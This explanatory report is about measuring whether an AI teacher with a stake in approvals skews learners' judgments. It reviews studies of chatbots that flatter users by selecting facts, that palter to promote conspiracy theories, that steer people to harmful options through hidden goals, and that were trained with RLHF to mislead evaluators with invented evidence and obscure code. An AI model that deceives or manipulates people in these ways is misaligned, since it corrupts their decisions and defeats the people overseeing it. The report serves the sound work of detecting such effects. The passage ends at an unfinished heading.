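Each user is undecided between a true and a false view. In every round she voices one of them, and the chatbot looks at two facts and passes on one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true view. At least one of the two facts therefore supports the false view in 64% of rounds, so a chatbot that never lies but always picks the more agreeable fact can find support for the false view that often. A chatbot that picked at random would pass on a fact supporting the false view 40% of the time.

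Chandra and colleagues counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. Half did so with a chatbot that always flattered them and could lie. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it stayed higher than with an impartial chatbot, even when the truthful chatbot picked the agreeable fact in only a tenth of its replies.

The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and who estimated how often it did. These users went wrong much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. They were also more vulnerable to the chatbot that told only the truth than to the one that could lie, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. The result resembles Bayesian persuasion in economics, where the learner knows how the other side chose the evidence. Warning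 the engineers about the AI's incentive is therefore worth doing, but it can't replace checking what the AI selected.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with true claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with real people and language models, four online experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants then rated their belief again. An automated check against the web classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

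In the first two experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. Participants also found the model about equally unbiased whichever side it took. A survey asking engineers whether their course seemed fair would probably be just as uninformative.

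In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by 4.55 points when the model argued for a theory (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 6.58) and fell by 10.98 points when it argued against one. The restriction cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and made no clear difference to debunking.

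The restriction did this partly by removing false claims. Without it, 22.8% of the checkable claims that standard GPT-4o made in favour of the theories were false; with it, 5.9% were. The restriction also stopped some of the advocacy. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did make the case, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the restriction. The averages imply that belief rose by roughly 8 points in the conversations where it made the case, well above the headline figure of 4.55.

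The model could still stress the suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Misleading people with true statements is known as paltering. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion the claims support, and a fact-checker who works line by line checks only the individual claims.

The experiment does not fully isolate paltering, because a few false claims remained and another AI model did the fact-checking. The researchers also call its results exploratory. But falsehoods are unlikely to explain the whole rise. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points with the restriction and 11.5 without it. The instruction to be accurate may also have discouraged some of the more misleading selections of facts. An AI rewarded for approval, and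 required only to get each sentence past a fact-checker, would lack that discouragement.

Corrections worked well, at least straight away. After each conversation that promoted a theory, an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. A selective course contains few false claims to rebut, so the engineers would instead need to see the summer plans that the AI left out.

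The fourth experiment used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Models evidently differ widely in how readily they will mislead, so a utility can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

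### How common is misleading with the truth?

A persuader who can lie freely has little need to mislead with true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on human and AI persuaders, some of whom argued for wrong answers. Of the AI conversations, 37% contained true but misleading statements and 51% contained false ones. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without any false ones. This is the best argument for fact-checking, since on these figures nearly every conversation with misleading statements also contained a false one that a checker could catch.

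But those persuaders had no fact-checker to get past. A teacher that loses reward for false statements but still gains from approval has a reason to seek that approval with true ones. Adding a second check for misleading statements may not help much, because judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Their agreement was between about 0.35 and 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

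Training can also make paltering more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes an AI marketplace assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The paper estimates how much each of four misleading habits reduced the benefit users got from their decisions. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale, making it the most harmful of the four after training. The grid AI's reward for approvals is a similar pressure, although this result does not show that the grid AI would respond in the same way.

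### AI agents misled by truthful posts

If people struggle to spot selection, the utility might ask another AI to review the course. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. Their learners are language models, not people, so the results don't directly show how engineers would respond.

For each of 1,090 rumours about six real events, Hu and colleagues assembled a feed of posts that agreed with the source records but suggested the rumour. One feed reported that a police officer was present when the Charlie Hebdo attack began and that he later died. Agents concluded that he was the first victim, which neither fact establishes. In another feed, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the agents took 13 to be the number of hostages.

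Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, while the most resistant, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 42%. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted and when another model reviewed the posts and the agents' reasons. The agents and the reviewing model all worked from the same selected material, so their agreement added no evidence. In a smaller test with three models, agents called the rumours true in 57% to 89% of readings with the posts, compared with 6% to 20% when they had only general knowledge.

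Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was not always a factual error. The agents erred by treating the posts as proof.

This study also gives some evidence about the effect of post order. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance fell from 77.0% to 69.7% when the researchers left out the step that arranged the posts. Leaving it out also changed other parts of the procedure, so the drop is only a rough estimate of that effect.

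A reviewer might look instead for the examples that influence the learner most. Hu and colleagues found that an agent's belief weakened more when they removed the post that had the strongest effect by itself than when they removed a random one. But in artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact, agents responded to individual posts in much the same way whether the posts properly supported the conclusion or only hinted at it. So the case that changes an engineer's mind may be either the most misleading one in the course or the most instructive.

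The researchers had more success with a monitor that warned agents when no single post directly established a claim. Together with the option to answer "uncertain", it raised the agents' accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. This would work less well for the grid, because a new concept usually depends on a pattern across many cases. The monitor found direct support for only 39% of true claims, so a similar check would probably flag many honest lessons.

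### Recording what the teacher left out

The bias in the course on the grid is visible only when someone compares the course with the records. If the AI had drawn 20 plans at random from all 200, it would have picked 18 or more successes about once in 400 times. This calculation requires the full list of plans and their outcomes, so a test has to record every example and how it turned out, including the examples the teacher withheld.

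The utility should compile that list itself, because an AI that supplies its own pool of cases could select them before the record begins. If the AI adapts the course to each engineer, as Batista and Griffiths' chatbot did, evaluators also need each engineer's guesses and the cases that followed, in order. Twenty courses could together cover the records fairly even if each engineer saw only the cases that suited her.

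A lopsided sample can be good teaching. Flight instructors show trainees far more engine failures than they will ever meet. A course on the grid might likewise concentrate on rare overloads, or pair a good plan with a bad one that looks almost the same. This doesn't harm the engineers' thresholds as long as the engineers know the sample is unusual and learn the real share of good plans elsewhere.

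Concepts are harder to record than cases because the utility can list every past plan but not every way of dividing them up, especially when the AI knows distinctions that nobody else does. In the example, someone could think to check the season. But if only the AI has noticed the feature that separates good plans from bad, the full records may look balanced, and the omission will show up only when engineers judge plans whose quality the utility already knows.

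## Comparing learners of a neutral and an interested teacher

Checking the grid AI's course against the full records can reveal a lopsided sample, but not how far the course shifted the engineers' verdicts or whether the AI's stake in approval contributed to the shift.

The most reliable test is a randomised trial in which the utility assigns engineers to four groups. One group spends the lesson time on something unrelated. Each of the other three learns the concept from a different teacher: a neutral one, one that gains when learners approve plans (the approval teacher), or one that gains when they reject plans (the rejection teacher). Everyone then judges the same plans, half of them good and half bad according to ground truth. Because chance decides who gets which teacher, differences between the groups that are too large to be noise must come from the teaching. The figures below are invented.

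| Teacher | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Neutral | 82% | 30% |
| Gains from approval | 88% | 42% |
| Gains from rejection | 72% | 20% |

The effect of a stake in approval is the difference between the approval teacher's group and the neutral group, calculated separately for the two kinds of plan:

good plans: 88% − 82% = 6 points

bad plans: 42% − 30% = 12 points

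Two out of three extra approvals therefore went to bad plans. All three taught groups have a d′ close to 1.4, so almost all of the difference between them is in their approval thresholds.

Engineers taught by the approval teacher approve 28 points more of the good plans than untaught engineers do, and only two points more of the bad ones. A utility that made only this comparison would probably call the course a success. The neutral group shows that the same lesson time could have cut approvals of bad plans by ten points.

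The comparison can also clear an interested teacher. If the engineers it taught approved more good plans and fewer bad ones than the neutral group, the teacher's stake would not have harmed their verdicts, and may even have led to a better course.

### When no teacher is truly neutral

A teacher can favour one side without having a stake in the outcome. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) describes conversations between American voters and three language models during the 2024 presidential campaign. All three models consistently presented views favourable to Joe Biden, whatever the voter's starting position, and voters leaned further towards him afterwards. Similarly, an ordinary model that a utility used as its neutral teacher might present AI-made plans too favourably.

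Two teachers with opposite stakes get around part of this problem. Let f be the share of bad plans that engineers would approve after a perfectly even-handed lesson, and b the extra share they approve because of a lean that all the teachers have in common. The stake in approval adds s, and the stake in rejection takes away t. The approval rates for bad plans under the approval teacher (a) and the rejection teacher (r) are then:

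a = f + b + s

r = f + b − t

a − r = s + t

The common lean, b, cancels out. In the example, a − r is 22 points, so the two stakes move verdicts by 11 points each on average. Now suppose the neutral teacher has an additional lean of its own, e. Its engineers approve n = f + b + e of the bad plans, and the comparison with the approval teacher gives:

a − n = s − e

If the neutral teacher happens to push towards approval as hard as the interested one, the difference is zero and the stake looks harmless.

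In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. On topics that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral version still moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, even though it declined to take a side on 76% of the questions in a political test.

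Compared with this neutral version, the liberal one seemed to have no effect. On a log-odds scale where positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction, its coefficients were 0.01 for Democrats and 0.20 for Republicans, neither distinguishable from zero. The conservative version's coefficients were 1.44 and 1.42, so the two slanted versions differed by 1.43 for Democrats and 1.22 for Republicans. If the researchers had compared only the liberal and neutral groups, they would have missed the large effect of the model's slant.

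The common lean cancels only if it adds the same amount in both groups, which can't happen when one group already approves nearly everything. Comparing thresholds rather than percentages reduces this problem. The difference between opposed teachers also leaves out any harm they both do. If every teacher made the engineers too trusting, a − r could be small while all the groups approved too many bad plans. We also can't tell from the difference how much each stake contributed, since 22 points could be 11 from each or 22 from one and 0 from the other. The trial therefore still needs the neutral and untaught groups.

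### Giving a teacher an interest

An evaluator can give a teacher a stake by prompting or training it. With a prompt, the evaluator tells the model that it scores points when learners approve. A prompt is quick to write, and the same underlying model can teach every group, so the teachers have the same knowledge. But a model may not follow the prompt. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. A prompted model may also use crude methods that engineers notice, whereas training reinforces whatever worked on earlier learners.

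Training is closer to the case of the grid AI, whose developers rewarded approvals. But it changes more than the incentive, because after thousands of practice lessons the approval teacher may explain things better than a neutral teacher that never practised. The rejection teacher is a fairer comparison, because developers can train it from the same starting model as the approval teacher, with the same amount of practice and the opposite reward. They could also give the neutral teacher the same practice and reward it for something unrelated to verdicts, such as finishing on time.

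One training run for each teacher isn't enough, because two runs with identical rewards can produce models with different habits. If 100 engineers all learn from one approval teacher, their verdicts are strong evidence about that particular model but much weaker evidence about rewarding approvals in general.

The teachers also need the same records, tools and lesson time. If only the approval teacher could run the grid simulator, its engineers might approve more plans because they had learned more. However, an interested teacher might win approvals by prolonging the lesson, and a comparison with fixed lesson times would miss this effect. A utility that will let its AI teach without a time limit should therefore add groups with no limit.

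Engineers should not know which teacher they have, because someone who expects a sales pitch may reject plans whatever the lesson contains. The people who establish ground truth, answer the engineers' questions or analyse the verdicts should not know either. No teacher should see the test plans, since it could then tell the engineers how to answer. Engineers from different groups should not discuss the study with each other, though this may be hard to prevent if they share a control room.

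### How many engineers the trial needs

Suppose the neutral group approves 30% of bad plans and the utility wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. These choices put 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula for the number of independent verdicts in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 1,370

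The term in square brackets measures how much the yes-or-no verdicts vary. The difference in the denominator is squared, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many verdicts.

But one engineer's verdicts aren't independent, because a trusting engineer tends to trust plan after plan. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one engineer's verdicts are than those of different engineers. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each engineer gives the same verdict every time. If each engineer judges m bad plans, the number of verdicts needed grows by this factor:

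1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each engineer judges 20 bad plans and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,680 verdicts on bad plans, which requires 134 engineers, so four groups need 536. Each engineer judges 40 plans in total because the test must also include good plans.

Longer tests reduce the number of engineers needed, but only up to a point. If each engineer judged 100 bad plans, a group would still need 82 engineers, and no number of plans could bring that below 69. If ρ were 0.2, a test with 20 bad plans would need about 330 engineers per group. More engineers also can't make up for a narrow choice of plans. If all 20 bad plans have the same flaw, the trial measures only how the stake affects verdicts on that flaw.

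A trial with opposed teachers needs far fewer engineers. If the approval teacher raises approvals of bad plans from 30% to 35% and the rejection teacher lowers them to 25%, the groups differ by ten points, and detecting that difference takes only 32 engineers per group. This assumes that the two stakes shift verdicts by about the same amount.

Few utilities can spare hundreds of engineers for a trial. With 15 in each group, a comparison between the approval teacher and the neutral one could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached about 45%. If such a trial found no significant difference, the teacher's stake could still be leading engineers to approve a dangerous number of bad plans.

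### A neutral agent and two with hidden goals

The published experiments each contain only part of this design. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral AI directly with interested ones. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical problems, either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional difficulties (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each problem had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

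The researchers assigned the agents at random and used prompts to give some of them an interest in the user's choice. An interested agent scored 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. A second interested agent also had a list of tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. The researchers instructed the neutral agent to give unbiased help for the user's benefit.

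| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases. These are from the detailed results.)

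People moved to a harmful option more than twice as often with an interested agent as with a neutral one when choosing purchases, and more than three times as often when dealing with emotional problems. The list of tactics made no significant difference to these choices, so a goal alone was enough to produce the shift. Most participants still called the interested agents helpful. Sabour and colleagues treated each person's three answers as independent, which they were not, but the effect is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this. Even if all three answers had been perfectly correlated, the test statistic for harmful purchases would have fallen only from 5.1 to 2.9.

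The stake's share of the gap is harder to determine because the neutral agent also steered people, towards the best option. On a ten-point scale, the average rating of the best purchase rose by 1.00 with the neutral agent and fell by 0.60 with the agent that had only a hidden goal, so more than half of that gap came from good advice. Ratings of the harmful purchase that the interested agents were promoting rose by 0.21 with the neutral agent and 1.50 with the hidden-goal agent, so the stake accounts for most of that gap.

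The study had no group without an agent, so the neutral agent's own figures are hard to interpret. The 28.3% who moved to a harmful purchase may have changed their minds anyway, or the neutral agent may have been biased, as Sabour and colleagues suspect. The figure also includes people who switched from one harmful option to another.

All the agents had the participant's personality scores, and conversations lasted about 11 turns in every group. But the agents differed in other ways besides their interest. The interested agents also reasoned about the person's beliefs and vulnerabilities, a step missing from the description of the neutral agent. And their interest always favoured a harmful option. For the grid, this would be like testing the engineers only on bad plans, which can't show whether a teacher with a stake also helps them recognise good ones.

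### DeepMind's one-sided control cards

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, but did not compare an interested AI with a neutral one. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, learned more about it, and gave their view again. Two groups learned by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal in both. For one group, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other, they did not mention such cues and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The control group turned over information cards instead.

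The cards were also one-sided. For example, people assigned to the riskier of two funds read three arguments for it and three against the safer one. The study gives its main results as odds ratios relative to the group that read cards. An odds ratio of 1 means that the odds of a change were the same after a slanted conversation as after slanted reading, even if both changed many minds. In public policy and finance, both versions of the model generally moved beliefs more often than the cards did. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often than the cards. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so this result doesn't mean that the model had little influence.

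The studies could have supported a comparison between models with opposite goals. Researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a policy, for instance, but pooled both directions into a single measure of movement towards the assigned side. Comparing the final views of people who had heard opposite sides would show how much the model's goal mattered, because any lean common to both sides would cancel out.

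The studies are more informative about whether manipulative language predicts success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not, yet beliefs and behaviour did not differ significantly between the two groups. Instructions to manipulate did strengthen more beliefs in finance and reverse more in health.

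Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while vilifying outsiders and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, a utility that ranked courses by the number of manipulative phrases in the transcripts could easily get the order wrong.

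The results also depended on who took part. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded significantly differently from people in the UK or the US, so members of the public recruited online may be a poor guide to how grid engineers would respond.

### Products sponsored by lottery

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect of a stake in another way. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, a random fifth of which were sponsored. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they were on average no better or worse than the rest. People choosing on merit would therefore have picked one about 20% of the time, and book quality can't explain a much higher share.

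| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

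The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but active persuasion raised the share of readers choosing them by 34 points over neutral wording. The five models that powered the chatbots did not differ significantly. Hidden persuasion was weaker but still doubled the share expected by chance. Readers did not seem to regret their choices, since they kept the book about as often in every group when offered a dollar instead. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in each group that had faced persuasion.

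Choosing a book isn't right or wrong in the way that a plan can be good or bad, so an extra sponsored choice was not necessarily a mistake. But the utility could use the lottery on the grid, rewarding the AI only for approvals of plans that involve randomly chosen lines, and then compare each engineer's verdicts on rewarded and unrewarded plans. An engineer's general trustfulness would affect both kinds of plan equally and cancel out. For the same reason, this comparison would not detect the effect of a lesson that made engineers more willing to approve every plan, so it can't replace the neutral group.

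### Telling learners about the interest

The engineers may well guess that the AI gains from approval, and honesty is a good reason to tell them, but it is less clear that telling them would protect them. In the shopping experiment, the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with a warning and labels could be due to chance. Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised the model's political bias moved about as far as people who did not, although this was only a correlation.

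*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a much stronger effect when people saw exactly what the AI was trying to do. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue with facts and evidence. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would take, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

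Support for the chatbot's side rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it, as at least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The chatbot's server never received data on who had seen which notice, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to the warning. A utility that tests warnings should copy this precaution.

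The wording may explain why disclosure worked here but not in the shop. The shoppers knew the chatbot would promote some products but had not read its instructions. The tasks were also very different, and because the instructions were given together, nobody knows which part made the difference.

The policy issues had no ground truth, so the halved effect may reflect only general scepticism, like that of the jurors who heard the New Jersey instruction.

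In a trial meant to measure the effect of a teacher's stake, warning only the interested teachers' groups would mix the effect of the warning with the effect of the stake. The utility could instead tell all learners, truthfully, that their teacher may gain from approvals, from rejections or from neither. To test disclosure, it could then tell a random half of each group which of these applies to their teacher.

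That second comparison needs a large sample. Suppose the stake adds five points to approvals of bad plans and disclosure halves the effect. On the same assumptions as before, detecting the halving would take about 1,060 engineers in each of four groups (neutral and approval teachers, with and without disclosure). Replacing the neutral teacher with an equally effective rejection teacher would reduce this to about 255 per group.

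The engineers need a full account afterwards, whatever they hear beforehand. Sabour and colleagues told participants which options were best and explained the harm in the others. The utility should go through the misjudged plans with the engineers and retest the engineers before they review real plans. Most of the shoppers who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship, so telling the engineers that the teacher had a stake may not be enough to undo the teacher's effect on them.

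### AI learners as stand-ins

Language models playing the part of engineers could take the course thousands of times at little cost. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, lists the result that best supports using them. Across 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the effects on people at about 0.85 to 0.94. But a high correlation means only that the model tended to predict larger effects where people showed them, and it could still overstate every effect by half. Survey experiments are also far simpler than a course that adapts to the learner.

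Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, identify a deeper problem. In a real trial, teaching can change an engineer's verdicts but not her age or her years of experience. A simulated engineer begins as a short description, L, and the model fills in everything else from the conversation. If the approval teacher uses simple language, the model may start to play a junior engineer who trusts the AI. With a more technical teacher, the same description may turn into a sceptical veteran. Writing Y for the verdict, a for the teacher and x for everything about the person that could matter, the average verdicts are:

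real trial: Σ E(Y | a, x) P(x | L)

simulated trial: Σ E(Y | a, x) P(x | a, L)

E(Y | a, x) is the average verdict of people of type x after teacher a, and P is how common that type is. In the simulated trial, the mix of people depends on the teacher, so the difference between the groups' average verdicts combines the effect of teaching with a difference between the people, even though both groups started from identical descriptions.

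To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people about something the treatment could not have changed. The utility might ask its simulated engineers after the course how many years they have worked on the grid. If z stands for the possible answers, the gap between groups taught by teachers a and n is:

½ Σ |P(z | a) − P(z | n)|

This measure is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In small samples, chance alone keeps it above 0. Lin and colleagues reduced the bias by adding task-relevant details to the descriptions, so that the model had less to fill in. Less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

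*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reported only a weak relationship between how realistic simulated responses look and how accurately they reproduce a treatment's effect. Making the responses more realistic could lower that accuracy. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated people with matched human participants. Their changes in belief differed significantly, except with some models when the simulations started from realistic initial views. For a concept that no engineer has met before, nobody knows what a realistic initial view would be.

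A simulated learner can also change how the teacher behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative cues more often in synthetic conversations than with real people, so a test with simulated learners could be misleading even if it measured only the teacher's conduct.

AI learners are worth studying for their own sake if AI systems will review plans. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on shopping online, choosing fixes for software and finding a safe download, with advice from another AI that knew the right answer. Helpful advice raised their success rate by 19.9 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points. The models that did best without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. However, when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action, they could usually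 tell helpful advice from harmful advice. The study used only 24 tasks. It also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would be easier or harder to mislead.

For a trial on people, simulated engineers are most useful in rehearsal. They can reveal that the teacher ignores its stake, that a lesson gives away the test answers, or that a plan's description makes no sense. Measuring how far the stake moves human engineers' verdicts still requires testing people.

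## Testing approval on plans of known quality

A trial with neutral and interested teachers can show that a teacher's stake shifted the engineers' verdicts. To find out whether the shift did harm, the utility has to know which of the approved plans were good. That requires a test set of plans whose quality the evaluators know and the engineers don't.

### Building the test set

Some problems have answers that anyone with enough computing power can check. On a small network, for example, a program can try every combination of switched-off lines and find each overload. For larger networks, the utility can use past plans and their outcomes, but a single outcome is unreliable evidence of a plan's quality because the weather can make a sound plan fail or a reckless one succeed. Running each old plan through a simulator under many kinds of weather would grade it more fairly.

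Evaluators can also pair a good plan with a flawed copy. They change one detail in the copy, such as moving a repair from April to July, and confirm in the simulator that it fails.

The last method, called sandwiching, uses learners who are less capable than the AI and experts who are more capable. At the utility, junior engineers could take the AI's course on something that senior engineers already understand. The senior engineers would write the answer key and have no contact with the juniors until the marking. Sandwiching can't test how the AI teaches a concept that no human understands, but it lets the utility watch the same AI teach one that experts can check.

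With any of these methods, the answer key has to come from somewhere other than the teacher, unlike in the chess study, where AlphaZero supplied its own. The key will still contain mistakes, and their effect is easy to calculate if half the plans are good and the mistakes are random. Let H be the true correct approval rate, F the true false approval rate, and e the share of plans with the wrong label. The measured rates are then:

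measured H = (1 − e)H + eF

measured F = (1 − e)F + eH

measured H − measured F = (1 − 2e)(H − F)

If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, engineers who approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones will appear to approve 74% and 26%, and their d′ will appear to be 1.29 instead of 1.68. Random mistakes therefore make learning look smaller than it is. Mistakes that favor the AI are worse, because approvals of bad plans then count as correct.

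The good and bad plans should also look equally attractive before the course. If the bad ones are obviously bad, engineers will reject them whatever the AI has taught, and evaluators will miss a fall in the threshold. Evaluators can have engineers who haven't taken the course rate all the plans, then pair each good plan with a bad one that got a similar rating.

Some of the bad plans should use the new concept wrongly. If the course teaches that certain lines share their load in a helpful way, the test should include plans that rely on this where it doesn't hold. Otherwise engineers could score well by approving any plan that mentions the concept.

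### The plans approved only after teaching

The most direct check is to take the plans that engineers reject before the course and approve after it, and measure what share of them are good. In the first table of this report, when the engineers only became readier to approve, they approved 20 more good plans and 18 more bad ones, so about 53% of the additional approvals went to good plans. When they also learned something, they approved 35 more good plans and five more bad ones, which raised the share to 87.5%.

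Whether a given share is high enough depends on the cost of each error. As before, let A be the cost of approving a bad plan and R the cost of rejecting a good one. The additional approvals do more good than harm if:

share of good plans > A / (A + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, the share must exceed 50%. If approving a bad plan is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the share must exceed 75%, and if it is eight times as bad, about 89%. The engineers in the mixed case would meet the 75% standard and narrowly miss the 89% standard.

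A share of good plans above 50% among the added approvals does not show that the engineers learned anything. Those in the bare-shift case reached 53% because they had been strict before the course, so the plans just below their cut-off were still slightly more likely to be good than bad. Evaluators need to compare the share with what the same engineers would have achieved by only relaxing their standard. If the engineers rated every plan before the course, evaluators can lower the cut-off on those ratings until the total number of approvals matches the total after the course. If the course taught something, the share of good plans should be higher among the approvals added after it than among those added by lowering the cut-off.

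Totals can also mislead, because engineers withdraw approvals as well as add them. In the same table's better-judgment case, approvals rose by 20 for good plans and fell by 11 for bad ones, so a share calculated from those totals would make no sense. Where they can, evaluators should count individual changes in both directions, which requires showing each engineer the same plan twice. She may remember her first verdict or change her mind about a close call. An untaught group that judges the plans twice shows how many verdicts change without teaching. Alternatively, evaluators can use two matched sets of plans, reverse their order for half the engineers, and compare only totals.

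The check needs a large test set because most verdicts won't change. If engineers approve only 40 more plans and 35 of those are good, the 95% margin of error on the share that are good is about ten points. The margin is wider if a few trusting engineers account for most of the changes.

### Training a model to win approval

The best-known measurement of false approvals comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers changed an AI's answers by training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then tested whether people who had taken no course could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

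In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answer. The other option was the wrong answer that had received the most votes, so both looked plausible. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. About 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was actually correct.

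For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, which are models that predict human ratings. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one on ordinary chatbot users' preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
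|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, the two figures people usually quote. The models barely improved at the tasks. The researchers calculated false approvals only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

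In the first row, more than half of the verdicts were wrong after training, which is worse than a coin toss. A lower threshold can't explain this alone. About half of the model's answers were right, so someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would still judge about half of them correctly. The wrong answers must have become more convincing than the right ones.

The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. The trained reading model invented evidence more persuasively, picked misleading fragments from the passage, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on running tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was readable enough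 for people to find the mistake. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 for the untrained model's.

When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the reward for looking right, rather than training itself, caused the larger rise.

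### The dispute over the training setup

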